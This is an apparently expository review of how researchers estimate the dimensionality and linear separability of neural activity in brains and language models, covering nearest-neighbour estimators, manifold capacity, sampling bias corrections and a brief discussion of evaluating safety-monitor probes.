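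The extra dimension can make generalisation worse. Suppose we train a probe to read tilt from the two bright pictures only, then test it on the dim ones. Neuron 3 fires 1 spike per second above its mean for left and 1 below for right. If neuron 4 varies by 2 in either direction, the widest-margin probe gives it twice the weight of neuron 3, because it separates the bright pictures more widely. Neuron 4's relation to tilt is reversed for dim pictures, so the dim-left picture scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and the probe misclassifies it as right-tilted. If neuron 4 varied by only 0.5, the score would be 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75 and the probe would be correct. The mixed split would still be learnable, as long as the noise was small enough relative to the weaker signal.

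A representation can be high-dimensional and still generalise well if the directions used for unusual distinctions carry less variance than those used for common ones. Bernardi and colleagues found that in monkey hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, readouts for some variables transferred to new conditions while shattering dimensionality stayed high. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* reports near-maximal shattering dimensionality in every cortical region it examined, even though other aspects of the geometry varied between regions.

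The best dimensionality also depends on how many examples a learner has. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) analyses a linear readout that learns several tasks with common underlying variables. With few examples, the best codes compress the less informative variables, which leaves the readout fewer misleading directions to fit. As the number of examples grows, higher-dimensional codes become preferable. A safety probe trained on a few hundred prompts is closer to the case with few examples.

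### Capacity in language models

Mamou and colleagues brought manifold capacity to language models in *Emergence of separable manifolds in deep language representations* (2020). They studied models such as BERT and found that manifolds for parts of speech emerged across the layers, particularly for words that can be more than one part of speech. The study is mainly of historical interest, because BERT-era models are far smaller than current ones and BERT doesn't generate text from left to right.

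Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Prompting* that different ways of prompting a model to do a task could produce similar performance while changing the geometry of its activations in different ways. They measured capacity by separating one category at a time from all the rest, so their values aren't directly comparable with capacities measured with labels assigned by coin flip.

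*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tracked manifold capacity as models reasoned in writing. The main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, is an open-weight model from Mistral. It evaluated 256 nested expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "xor", each with 31 operations to work out in order. It answered 99.2% correctly when it wrote out its steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

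For each operation, the researchers divided the activations into two manifolds according to whether the correct result was true or false. They then computed N*, the number of random dimensions needed to separate them, and reported capacity as 2/N*. At layer 20, capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote the result and soon fell back. It rose again, by less, when a later operation needed that result. Linear probes trained on the same activations still decoded the result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations, although capacity was by then close to its random baseline.

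Chun, Polo and Chung conclude that probes detect information the model has retained, whereas capacity detects information that is ready for use. One of their tests supports the claim about capacity. When they told the model to print asterisks where it would normally restate the inputs to an operation, the capacity for those inputs still rose at the right moment, so the rise was not just preparation for writing the inputs down. The same pattern appeared when the model judged whether applicants described in prose met a set of criteria. It also appeared in two Qwen2.5 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, though some of these models made many more errors.

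The gap between probes and capacity may also have a simpler cause. N* is the number of dimensions needed to separate all the activations, so a few that are hard to separate can lower capacity a great deal, even though a probe can misclassify them and still score above 90%. Like the participation ratio, capacity doesn't reflect changes of direction. In this study, the direction that separated "true" from "false" changed from one operation to the next, and between the moment the model solved an operation and the moment it reused the result. A probe with one fixed direction could therefore miss a result that was highly separable at both moments.

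All these models were small or medium-sized. The tasks all had a fixed structure, so the researchers knew when each result would be needed, which isn't the case in open-ended reasoning.

### What a safety label would change

Random labels make sense for a visual area because an experimenter doesn't know which distinctions the rest of the brain will need. A safety monitor needs one particular distinction, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose a model's activations for malware, fraud and weapons lie close together and far from those for cooking and gardening. This clustering lowers capacity for random labels, since many random splits would have to separate malware from fraud, but it makes harmful topics easier to separate from harmless ones. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about clusters of objects.

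The experimenter also decides what counts as a manifold. If each topic is a manifold, twenty harmful topics and twenty harmless ones give forty manifolds and a vast number of possible splits. Merging them into "harmful" and "harmless" leaves two manifolds and only one meaningful split, so random-label capacity no longer means much. The version with actual labels, 2/N*, still applies, and measures how easily a linear readout can separate these prompts under this definition of harm. The result may not hold for new prompts, because the calculation has no separate test set, and it can't detect distinctions that the model represents nonlinearly.

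Capacity is higher when positive labels are rare. If only a small fraction f of the manifolds is positive, capacity for points grows roughly in proportion to 1/(f |ln f|), so going from 1% positive to 0.1% raises it almost sevenfold. Chung and colleagues show that manifolds of radius R get this benefit only while f(1 + R²) is below 1. At 1% positive, the radius must be less than about 10. Much larger manifolds of dimension D have a capacity near 1/D however rare the positive label is. The benefit also requires a readout with an adjustable threshold, so that the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin.

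This kind of rarity concerns the share of topics that are harmful, and capacity doesn't depend on the share of requests that are harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. Evaluating a monitor for such unbalanced traffic therefore requires measuring its error rates on realistic requests, even if the two manifolds were easy to separate in the laboratory.

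Fuzzy labels are harder to accommodate. Reasonable people disagree about whether a question on lock-picking is harmful, and some prompts will get the "wrong" label whichever rule the researchers adopt. The standard theory requires a hyperplane with every activation on the correct side, which is impossible if the harmful and harmless manifolds truly overlap. Researchers may miss the overlap in a finite sample of prompts, because 400 points in 4,096 dimensions are separable under any labelling. They would see only a larger N*, which could also come from a manifold with a large radius or many dimensions. Chung and colleagues suggest allowing a small number of errors, as practical classifiers do, and leave the theory for that case to future work.

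## Why do estimators disagree about the same data?

Summaries of a spectrum, such as the stable rank and the participation ratio, can differ thirtyfold even though they use the same eigenvalues. Other estimators infer the intrinsic dimension from the distances between data points. These often disagree with the linear summaries and with each other. This can happen because the data are curved, because their dimension depends on the scale, or because there are too few points.

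### Distances to the nearest neighbours

If data points evenly fill a region of d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r of any point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling r doubles the number on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. We can therefore infer the dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows as r increases. This works even on a curved surface, because a small enough patch is nearly flat.

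The maximum-likelihood estimator, which the statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed in 2004, uses the distances from a point to its K nearest neighbours, r₁ to r_K. A ball that reaches only the kth neighbour fills a fraction (r_k/r_K)^d of the ball that reaches the Kth. For a neighbour picked at random from inside the larger ball, this fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It follows that the natural logarithm of r_K/r_k averages 1/d, so the estimate is the number of inner neighbours divided by the sum of their logarithms:

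d ≈ (K − 1) / [ln(r_K/r₁) + ln(r_K/r₂) + … + ln(r_K/r_K₋₁)]

If a point's four nearest neighbours lie at distances of 5, 7, 8 and 10, the logarithms of 10/5, 10/7 and 10/8 are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.22. Their sum is 1.27, so the estimated dimension at that point is 3/1.27, or about 2.4. The method then averages over all the points. It assumes that the density of points is uniform out to the Kth neighbour, which is a strong assumption for real data.

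*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which assumes uniform density only as far as each point's second neighbour. It divides the distance to the second neighbour by the distance to the first, giving a ratio μ. In d dimensions, the chance that μ exceeds m is m^−d. The chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is therefore 50% on a line, 25% on a plane and less than 0.1% in ten dimensions. These chances don't depend on how dense the points are, because packing them more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor.

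In the form given in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024), the estimate is the number of points divided by the sum of the logarithms of their ratios:

d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Here it is for five points.

| Point | First neighbour | Second neighbour | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
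| B | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| C | 5.0 | 7.0 | 1.40 | 0.336 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.588 |
| E | 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.50 | 1.253 |

The logarithms add up to 2.495, so the estimate is 5/2.495, or 2.0. Point E contributes half the sum. To limit the influence of such points, Facco and colleagues sorted the ratios, plotted −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the fraction of ratios no larger than μ, and fitted a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is d, and they could leave out the largest tenth of the ratios without moving the other points on the plot. Fitted to points A through D, the line gives 2.7 instead of 2.0. With five points, the standard error is about 0.9, so this difference means little.

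With 2,500 points, the method worked well on simple shapes. Facco and colleagues obtained 13.9 for a uniform cloud in 14 dimensions and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme outliers, they obtained 6.05 when they used every ratio and 22.2 when they left out the largest tenth of the ratios.

GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, uses the ratio of distances to farther neighbours, commonly the kth and the 2kth. With k = 1 it is the same as TwoNN. For larger k there is no simple formula, so a computer searches for the dimension d that makes the observed ratios most likely. Denti, Doimo and colleagues developed GRIDE in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) because noise can dominate the shortest distances. TwoNN gave 2.99 for a slightly noisy spiral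 that was one-dimensional before the noise was added. Farther neighbours also make each ratio more informative, because the ratios expected in different dimensions overlap less as k grows (*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, 2025). However, the density must then be uniform out to the 2kth neighbour.

### Simulated recordings with a known dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of a real recording, so Altan, Solla and colleagues built artificial ones in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* (2021). They drew between 3 and 40 independent signals from firing rates recorded in the motor cortex of a reaching monkey. They mixed these signals with random weights into 96 channels, the number on their electrode array, and scaled each channel to run from 0 to 1. The resulting data are flat and have a known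 dimension.

In the nonlinear version, every channel passes through an exponential curve. At the main setting, the curve is so steep that a channel at half its maximum comes out at 0.03% of the maximum. This bends the data without changing the number of underlying signals. Some tests also add independent noise to each channel.

Altan and colleagues compared six estimators. Three were linear: the number of components needed for 90% of the variance, the participation ratio, and parallel analysis. Parallel analysis repeatedly shuffles each channel separately to destroy the correlations between channels, then counts the real eigenvalues that exceed the 95th percentile of their shuffled counterparts. The nonlinear methods were the maximum-likelihood estimator, TwoNN, and Fisher separability analysis, which infers dimension from how easily a hyperplane can separate one point from the rest.

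With six signals and no noise, all six methods were accurate on the flat data. On the nonlinear data, the linear methods greatly overestimated the dimensionality, by more than 400% in the worst case. The maximum-likelihood estimator and TwoNN stayed accurate, and Fisher separability gave slightly low estimates. Multiplying each channel by a random factor between 1 and 10 lowered most estimates but barely changed those from the maximum-likelihood estimator and TwoNN.

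The advantage of the nonlinear methods depended on having enough clean data. The maximum-likelihood estimator needed about 600 samples, or 30 seconds of recording, and TwoNN needed more than twice as many on nonlinear data. When noise had 1% of the signal's power, both overestimated the dimensionality of the nonlinear data by about 200%, giving around 18 dimensions instead of six. Parallel analysis stayed accurate on mildly nonlinear data, up to a setting that reduced values at half the maximum to about 2% of the maximum.

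Altan and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Use parallel analysis to get an upper limit on the dimension.
2. Remove noise by compressing the data to that many dimensions and reconstructing it, once with PCA and once with a neural network. The network compresses two halves of the channels separately and learns to make the two compressed versions match, which favours signals that both halves share over noise.
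3. If the network's reconstruction captures more variance than PCA's, treat the data as nonlinear and apply the maximum-likelihood estimator or TwoNN. Otherwise, use parallel analysis.

On three real recordings, the network captured 59% to 62% of the variance and PCA captured 51% to 56%, a gap the researchers interpreted as modest nonlinearity. The procedure reduces errors, but in simulations with noise at 20% of the signal's power, estimates for nonlinear data were still about double the true value after denoising.

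The estimate also depends on the rule for deciding which components to keep. Vaccari and colleagues compared several such rules on synthetic data and on recordings from parietal cortex. Altan and colleagues found that the variance threshold was the least accurate method they tested, even though they had set it at 90% because that gave the right answer on flat, noise-free data.

### How much ordinary tuning curves bend

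Altan and colleagues chose an exponential curve because standard statistical models use one to relate underlying signals to firing rates. Strong curvature can also arise without such a steep exponential. In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) studied a very familiar pattern in which each neuron fires most at a preferred value of some variable, such as a location or the angle of a line, and less as the variable moves away from it. Each neuron's tuning curve is bell-shaped, and the preferred values are spread over the variable's whole range.

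As the variable changes, some neurons fall silent and others become active, so the population's activity keeps turning in new directions, and it turns more often when tuning curves are narrower. For a single circular variable, the number of components needed to explain a given share of the variance is inversely proportional to the width of the tuning curves. If the standard deviation of each curve is 10% of the full range, the formula gives four or five components for 95% of the variance. If it is 1%, the formula gives 44, although the intrinsic dimension is still one.

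The number of components needed grows exponentially with the number of variables the neurons encode. De and Chaudhuri calculate that for neurons broadly tuned to eight variables, it takes more than 600,000 components to capture 95% of the variance. Their calculation assumes no noise and unlimited data, so neither noise nor limited data explains the gap between 8 and 600,000.

De and Chaudhuri found the same exponential growth without narrow tuning when a neuron's response is a product of its responses to separate variables, as when attention scales up the response to a picture. If the analyst doesn't subtract the mean, the participation ratios of the separate variables multiply, so ten variables that each have a participation ratio of 2 would together have one of 1,024.

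Linear counts from real recordings are far lower, often only a few dozen. De and Chaudhuri suggest that simple tasks may hide the curvature, or that some areas, such as motor cortex, may use flatter codes. They expect their result to apply best to sensory areas and the hippocampus. In those areas, a high linear count is poor evidence that the brain is tracking many variables.

### When the true dimension is high

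Nearest-neighbour methods err in the opposite direction. Their estimates are usually too low for high-dimensional data, because the theory requires a point's neighbours to lie within a small, uniform patch around it. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 4 times as many points on a plane but about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. With any realistic sample, a point's nearest neighbours in 20 dimensions are nearly as far away as everything else, well outside such a patch. Denti and colleagues therefore advise treating TwoNN's estimates for high-dimensional data as lower bounds.

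Altan and colleagues cite a rule that a related method, the correlation dimension, needs about 10^(d/2) samples to estimate d dimensions. For six dimensions that is 1,000 samples, close to what the maximum-likelihood estimator needed in their simulations. For 20 dimensions it is ten billion, or almost 16 years of recording at 50 milliseconds per sample. Ten thousand prompts to a language model would be enough for about eight dimensions.

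Fadanni and colleagues tried to get around this with a method that doesn't need close neighbours. They started from Erba and colleagues' full correlation integral, which subtracts the mean from the data, rescales every point to length 1, and measures what fraction of all pairs lie within each distance r. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so most pairs are about √2 apart, and they cluster more tightly around that distance as the dimension grows. The method fits this whole curve and can detect about 200 dimensions from as few as 20 points. It needs so few because it assumes the data form a flat cloud that looks the same in every direction. On a Swiss roll, which is a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, it gives a dimension of 2.73.

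Fadanni and colleagues therefore applied the method to many small neighbourhoods, an approach they called the local full correlation integral (lFCI). They discard neighbourhoods where the curve fits poorly or the data seem curved, and take the most common estimate among the rest. To detect curvature, they measure the distance from the neighbourhood's centre of mass to the closest data point and divide it by the typical distance between nearest neighbours. On a strongly curved patch, the centre of mass lies off the surface, so this ratio is large. They reject any neighbourhood where it exceeds 2. For the Swiss roll, lFCI gives a dimension of 2.04.

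They then ran several estimators on noise-free data from the benchmark of Altan and colleagues.

| Embedding | True dimension | Parallel analysis | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN | lFCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Linear | 10 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Linear | 20 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 16.7 |
| Linear | 40 | 29.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 29.3 |
| Nonlinear | 6 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
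| Nonlinear | 10 | 23.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Nonlinear | 20 | 26.0 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| Nonlinear | 40 | 29.3 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 17.4 |

On the linear data, the maximum-likelihood estimator gives a lower estimate when the true dimensionality is 40 than when it is six. An estimate of about 6 is therefore not enough to tell which of these datasets it came from. The table also shows a weakness in the recommended procedure, which uses parallel analysis as an upper limit. For the 40-dimensional data, parallel analysis gives 29, so the upper limit is below the true value.

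lFCI does better at 20 dimensions, but at 40 it also falls short. On the linear data, Fadanni and colleagues explain the shortfall by noting that several of the underlying signals had so little variance that they were practically indistinguishable from small noise. When they gave the signals equal variance, lFCI recovered the correct dimension. On the nonlinear data, the result depends heavily on which neighbourhoods count as reliable. Keeping those with a poor fit raised the estimate for 40 dimensions from 17 to 49.

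Those nonlinear data are also an odd test of curvature, because Fadanni and colleagues detected none in them. They attributed the difficulty to a dense core surrounded by a sparse periphery, so an estimator that fails on these data may still work well on a smoothly curved surface.

### Local and global dimension

Even with plenty of data, one dataset can have different dimensions at different scales. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 further directions. When they used all the points, neighbours were so close that the noise affected the distances between them, and TwoNN estimated a dimension above 2. In random subsets of about 1,000 points, neighbours were farther apart and the estimate settled at 2. In very small subsets it fell towards 1, because two points always lie on a line.

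Facco and colleagues recommend looking for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays the same. With GRIDE, one can look for a plateau by changing k, without discarding data. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) chose a k for each model at which the estimate was stable. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which applied GRIDE to the layers of language models, also advises trying several neighbourhood sizes. Two studies that use different values of k can report different dimensions for the same layer even if neither made a mistake.

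The participation ratio can also depend on scale. Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, took all the points within a distance r of a given point, computed their participation ratio, and averaged the result over many starting points. When r is large enough to include every point, this is the ordinary participation ratio. On a noisy spiral drawn in a plane, the measure was near 2 at small r because of the noise, fell towards 1 when r was large enough for the points within it to trace the curve, and returned to 2 when r took in the whole spiral.

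They applied it to recordings from mice, in groups of 100 neurons. In visual cortex, frontal cortex and the midbrain, the dimension at the smallest scale was on average 1.63 times the dimension at the largest, while in the visual thalamus it hardly changed. Similar activity patterns in the first three areas therefore differed from one another along more dimensions than the overall spread of the data would suggest. Noise could explain part of this difference, since independent noise in each neuron also adds the most dimensions at small scales.

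The choice of scale also affected comparisons between areas. While the mice performed a task, frontal cortex had a higher dimension than the midbrain. The difference was most prominent at small scales, so a single global participation ratio would have understated it.

### Interpreting a disagreement

A network with 256 recurrent units, trained by Fadanni and colleagues, shows how several of these effects combine. It learned to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as the stimulus appeared. The angle of the response and the time since the trial began describe its activity well. These two variables trace out a cone-shaped surface, so the intrinsic dimension should be about 2.

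Parallel analysis gave a dimensionality of 7, TwoNN gave 7.03, the maximum-likelihood estimator gave 3.34 and lFCI gave 2.35. The participation ratio can be close to 1 on this task because one component, roughly aligned with time, accounts for most of the variance.

The two estimates of 7 agree by accident. Parallel analysis counted the linear directions that the bent cone extends into, so 7 is a correct estimate of the embedding dimension. TwoNN was meant to measure intrinsic dimension, but small-scale noise inflated its estimate, which fell to 2.05 when Fadanni and colleagues thinned out the points. Agreement between a linear and a nonlinear method is therefore weak evidence that either has found the intrinsic dimension.

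Recordings from mouse visual cortex are harder to interpret. Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed the responses of about 10,000 neurons to 2,800 natural images, after removing variation that didn't depend on the image. About 1,200 components accounted for 95% of the variance, while the participation ratio was about 140. These numbers differ because the two measures weight small eigenvalues differently. TwoNN gave about 55 in one recording and 30 in another from the same mouse, while lFCI gave 215 and 189. The TwoNN estimates are probably too low, because the method is known to underestimate dimensions this high.

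Because lFCI found no curvature, Fadanni and colleagues concluded that the responses form a flat, high-dimensional manifold, but their curvature check is weak evidence. When points are so sparse that their directions from the centre are nearly perpendicular, each is about √2 times as far from its neighbours as from the centre. The check then gives about 0.7, far below the cutoff of 2, whatever surface the points came from. In these recordings, 95% of the neighbourhoods scored below 0.65. A sample of 2,800 responses from De and Chaudhuri's eight-variable code would also pass, because most of the responses would share almost no neurons with one another. The data support the high linear count well, but they don't show how many variables underlie it.

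## How does the estimate depend on the neurons and stimuli sampled?

A neural recording covers a small share of a brain area's neurons and an even smaller share of the stimuli an animal could encounter. Most estimates of dimension grow when researchers add neurons or stimuli, so a published estimate partly reflects the size of the experiment.

### From nine neurons to a million

Mazzucato and colleagues measured this growth in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*. They recorded 27 groups of 3 to 9 neurons in awake rats' gustatory cortex, the area that processes taste. In the five seconds before a taste arrived, the participation ratio averaged 2.6 and was about 0.26 higher for each extra neuron in the group. In the five seconds after, it averaged 2.0 and was 0.13 higher for each extra neuron.

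These two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers had 73 to 129 trials per session for the period before a taste but only 7 to 11 for each taste. Having fewer trials lowers the estimate. When they repeated the comparison with trials equal in number and length, the dimension was still lower after a taste, so the stimulus did reduce it.

Mazzucato and colleagues also worked out how the participation ratio (PR) should grow. If N neurons vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then with unlimited trials:

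1/PR = ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/N

With a correlation ρ of 0.1 between neurons, the participation ratio is 4.8 for 5 neurons, 50 for 100 and 91 for 1,000, and it can never exceed 1/ρ², or 100. From 3 to 9 neurons, it rises almost in proportion to the number of neurons, so it is hard to predict from such small groups where it will level off. If the neurons form clusters and correlate only within their own cluster, the limit is multiplied by the number of clusters.

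An estimate can also grow as neurons are added because of activity they don't share, as it does when neurons are independent. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues avoided this in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* (2016) by using factor analysis, which splits each neuron's variance into a part shared with other recorded neurons and a part unique to that neuron. They then counted the components needed to explain 95% of the shared variance.

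They applied this method to the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised monkeys facing a blank grey screen. The number of dimensions kept rising as they included more neurons, up to 80, and more one-second samples, up to 1,200, but the added components were minor. The largest component, in which most neurons rose and fell together, accounted for over 60% of the shared variance, and the five largest changed little between 20 and 80 neurons. A small recording can therefore be enough to identify the main directions of activity, even if the resulting count of dimensions is too low.

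Williamson and colleagues ran the same analysis on two simulated networks, each with 4,000 excitatory neurons. In the first, the neurons formed 50 clusters, and the number of shared dimensions levelled off at about 22 after roughly 100 neurons. The second had no clusters, and its neurons shared much less of their variance. They found no shared dimensions in it with 1,200 samples but many with 10,000, and the number was still rising at 500 neurons, the most they tested.

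The number of dimensions also kept growing with the number of neurons in much larger recordings of real brains. In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) imaged a million neurons across the cortex of mice that were free to run on a treadmill or groom themselves. Their software, *scaling_analysis*, counts only reliable dimensions. It finds patterns in one group of neurons that vary together with patterns in another group, which excludes noise confined to single neurons.

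Sixteen behaviour-related dimensions accounted for half of the variance. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, over 90% of the dimensions were unrelated to the mice's spontaneous movements or sensory input, and the researchers don't know what those dimensions do.

### What "no plateau" means

The result implies that a count of reliable dimensions from a few thousand neurons underestimates the number in the whole mouse cortex. That number is still finite, since it can't exceed the number of neurons.

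A measure of dimensionality can level off even while the number of dimensions keeps growing. Suppose the kth eigenvalue of a spectrum is 1/k², so the first is 1, the second is 1/4, and the third is 1/9. Every new component adds a real dimension, so a count of them increases without limit. The participation ratio, however, is 2.2 for ten components and 2.47 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 2.5.

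Wang, Mai and colleagues, in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, found both kinds of behaviour in one set of recordings. They imaged the whole brain of larval zebrafish, recording about 2,000 small regions per fish, each probably containing several neurons. As they included more regions, the participation ratio levelled off. They showed that its ceiling is the square of the average variance divided by the average squared covariance between different neurons. The ceiling is finite unless that average squared covariance shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

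In the same fish, random samples of different sizes had nearly the same spectrum when Wang and colleagues plotted each eigenvalue against its rank divided by the number of neurons. Doubling the sample therefore roughly doubles the number of components above a given variance, at least over the range where the curves match. A researcher who counted those components would miss the clear plateau in the participation ratio. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolated from mouse recordings and likewise found that the participation ratio should grow more slowly than the number of neurons.

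Manley and colleagues interpret their extra dimensions as an ever-increasing number of internal variables. A strongly curved code for a few variables, like the one produced by De and Chaudhuri's bell-shaped tuning curves, could also create equally reliable dimensions.

### When the task sets the limit

Adding neurons stops raising the estimated dimension once the task limits it. Gao and colleagues called this limit task complexity and used it to calculate the ceilings of 10.5 and 8.6 for their two reaching monkeys. For each task variable, they divided its range by the distance along it over which neural activity stays similar, then multiplied these ratios together and by a constant. The dimension can't exceed either the task complexity or the number of neurons.

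Suppose a monkey reaches in any direction, and its neural activity stays similar when the direction changes by less than about 90 degrees. The full circle then contains about four distinct directions. If each reach lasts 600 milliseconds and activity stays similar for 150 milliseconds, each reach also contains about four distinct periods. Together they allow about 16 distinct patterns of activity, so the dimension can't be much higher than 16.

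The dimensions Gao and colleagues measured were 68% and 53% of these ceilings, so the task explains much of why they were low. A low value is better evidence about the circuit when it is far below both the task complexity and the number of neurons. Even then, the ceiling doesn't depend only on the task, because it also depends on how quickly activity changes. Researchers estimate that speed from the recording, and it may partly depend on the circuit.

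The design of a prompt set can limit a language model's measured dimension in a similar way. Suppose a researcher combines five verbs with eight objects to make 40 requests. If each activation is the sum of one vector for the verb and another for the object, the centred activations span at most 4 + 7 = 11 directions. This limit comes from the template, even if the activation matrix has 4,096 columns.

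### How a finite sample biases the participation ratio

Varied stimuli don't solve the whole problem, because an experiment can only include so many of them. Chun and colleagues derived an approximation for the participation ratio of a matrix with P stimuli and Q neurons:

1/(naive estimate) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value)

The naive estimate is the participation ratio computed directly from the recorded matrix. The true value is what one would get with unlimited stimuli and neurons from the same sources. The reciprocal of the naive estimate is the sum of the reciprocals of the number of stimuli, the number of neurons and the true value, so the naive estimate is always lower than the smallest of those three numbers.

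The approximation assumes that the data are centred and that P, Q and the true value are all large. It also assumes that every stimulus produces an equally strong response overall and that every neuron is equally active overall. If only half the stimuli produced any response, the first term would double to 2/P.

Here are two examples:

- With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true value of 50, the sum is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the naive estimate is about 29.
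- With 48 prompts, 4,096 units and a true value of 100, the sum is 0.0208 + 0.0002 + 0.01 = 0.031, so the naive estimate is about 32.

In the second example, nearly all of the bias comes from having few prompts. The next table shows how the naive estimate depends on the number of prompts. It omits the term for units because a researcher who can see every unit in a layer isn't sampling them.

| Prompts | True value 30 | True value 100 | True value 1,000 |
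|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 18 | 32 | 46 |
| 483 | 28 | 83 | 326 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 98 | 833 |

With 48 prompts, true dimensionalities of 100 and 1,000 give naive estimates of 32 and 46. Solving the formula for the true value doesn't help much in this range, because a small error in the estimate produces a large error in the result. A naive estimate of 38 would imply a true value of about 180, while an estimate of 40 would imply 240.

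Unequal sample sizes can reverse a comparison of dimensions. Suppose a model's activations have a true dimension of 60 for harmful prompts and 45 for harmless ones. With 100 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, the naive estimates are 37.5 and 40.4, so the harmless prompts wrongly appear to have the higher dimension.

### Removing the repeats

The bias arises because the calculation compares each prompt with itself. If all the centred activations have the same length, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine of the angle between two prompts' activations, taken over every pair of prompts. Unrelated directions in a 100-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 0.01, which gives the correct participation ratio of 100.

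With 48 prompts there are 48 × 48 = 2,304 pairs, and 48 of them pair a prompt with itself. Those 48 pairs always have a squared cosine of 1, whatever the model represents. If the other pairs average 0.01, the overall average is about 0.031, and the participation ratio is about 33 instead of 100. In an unlimited set of prompts, a random pair would almost never contain the same prompt twice.

Sampling few units causes the same problem. The cosine between two activations is a sum over units, so squaring it pairs every unit with every other unit and with itself. With fewer units, the self-pairs are a larger share of all the pairs, which makes two unrelated activations look more alike than they would in the full population.

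Chun and colleagues remove these repeats by averaging only over different prompts and different units. Centring makes this harder, because the mean is also computed from the sampled prompts. Some terms in the full formula combine four prompts and two units. The corrected version keeps only the combinations without repeats, so it needs at least four prompts. Adding up all combinations and then subtracting those with repeats keeps the calculation fast enough for large matrices.

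This makes the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio each correct on average. Their ratio still has a small bias, because the average of a ratio isn't generally the ratio of the averages. Researchers can correct for the sampling of stimuli, neurons, or both. Another version uses two repeats of each stimulus to remove the bias from independent noise as well.

### Tests on brain recordings

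Chun and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with a true dimensionality of 50 and some added noise. The corrected estimate was close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, and slightly off when there were very few stimuli or neurons. The method didn't need any information about how they had generated the data.

They then used four sets of brain responses to natural images:

- calcium imaging of primary visual cortex in mice
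- electrical signals from visual area V4 in macaques
- spikes from inferior temporal cortex in macaques
- functional MRI of inferior temporal cortex in humans.

Nobody knows the true dimension of these responses, so the researchers checked how much each estimate changed when they used only part of a dataset. In all four datasets, the estimate with both corrections changed the least as they varied the number of images and the number of neurons, electrodes or voxels. Correcting only for images or only for neurons gave an estimate that hardly depended on the number corrected for but still depended on the other. The naive estimate depended on both.

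An estimate can be stable but wrong, although the simulated data suggest that this one is accurate. The test on brain data favored the correction because the researchers chose their subsets at random from each dataset, as the correction assumes. Real experiments rarely choose neurons at random. An electrode records the cells near it, and some microscopes record every cell in one region. Wang and colleagues predict that dimension grows differently with population size when researchers record all the neurons in one region than when they pick neurons at random from the whole brain. The four tests don't show how well the correction works on neurons that weren't chosen at random.

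### Forty-eight sentences in Llama 3

Chun and colleagues also tested the correction on a Llama 3 base model whose layers have 4,096 units. They used 483 sentences from a translation dataset, each in nine languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish, Kazakh and Greek. They computed the dimension of the sentences' last-token states separately for each language, then averaged the results. To see the effect of sample size, they repeated the calculation on random subsets of the sentences.

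In the model's last layer, correcting only for units gave an estimate about as poor as the naive one. This was expected, because the experiment included every unit. Correcting only for sentences worked as well as correcting for both. Anyone who studies a model with open weights can therefore ignore the sampling of units, but the sampling of prompts still matters.

The researchers next compared layers using a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The naive estimate was much too low, but it kept the broad shape of the profile across layers. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers that the naive one hid. The approximation explains both results. With 48 prompts, layers with true values of 60, 100 and 200 would have naive estimates of about 27, 32 and 39. These estimates stay in the right order because every layer has the same number of prompts, but the differences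 shrink.

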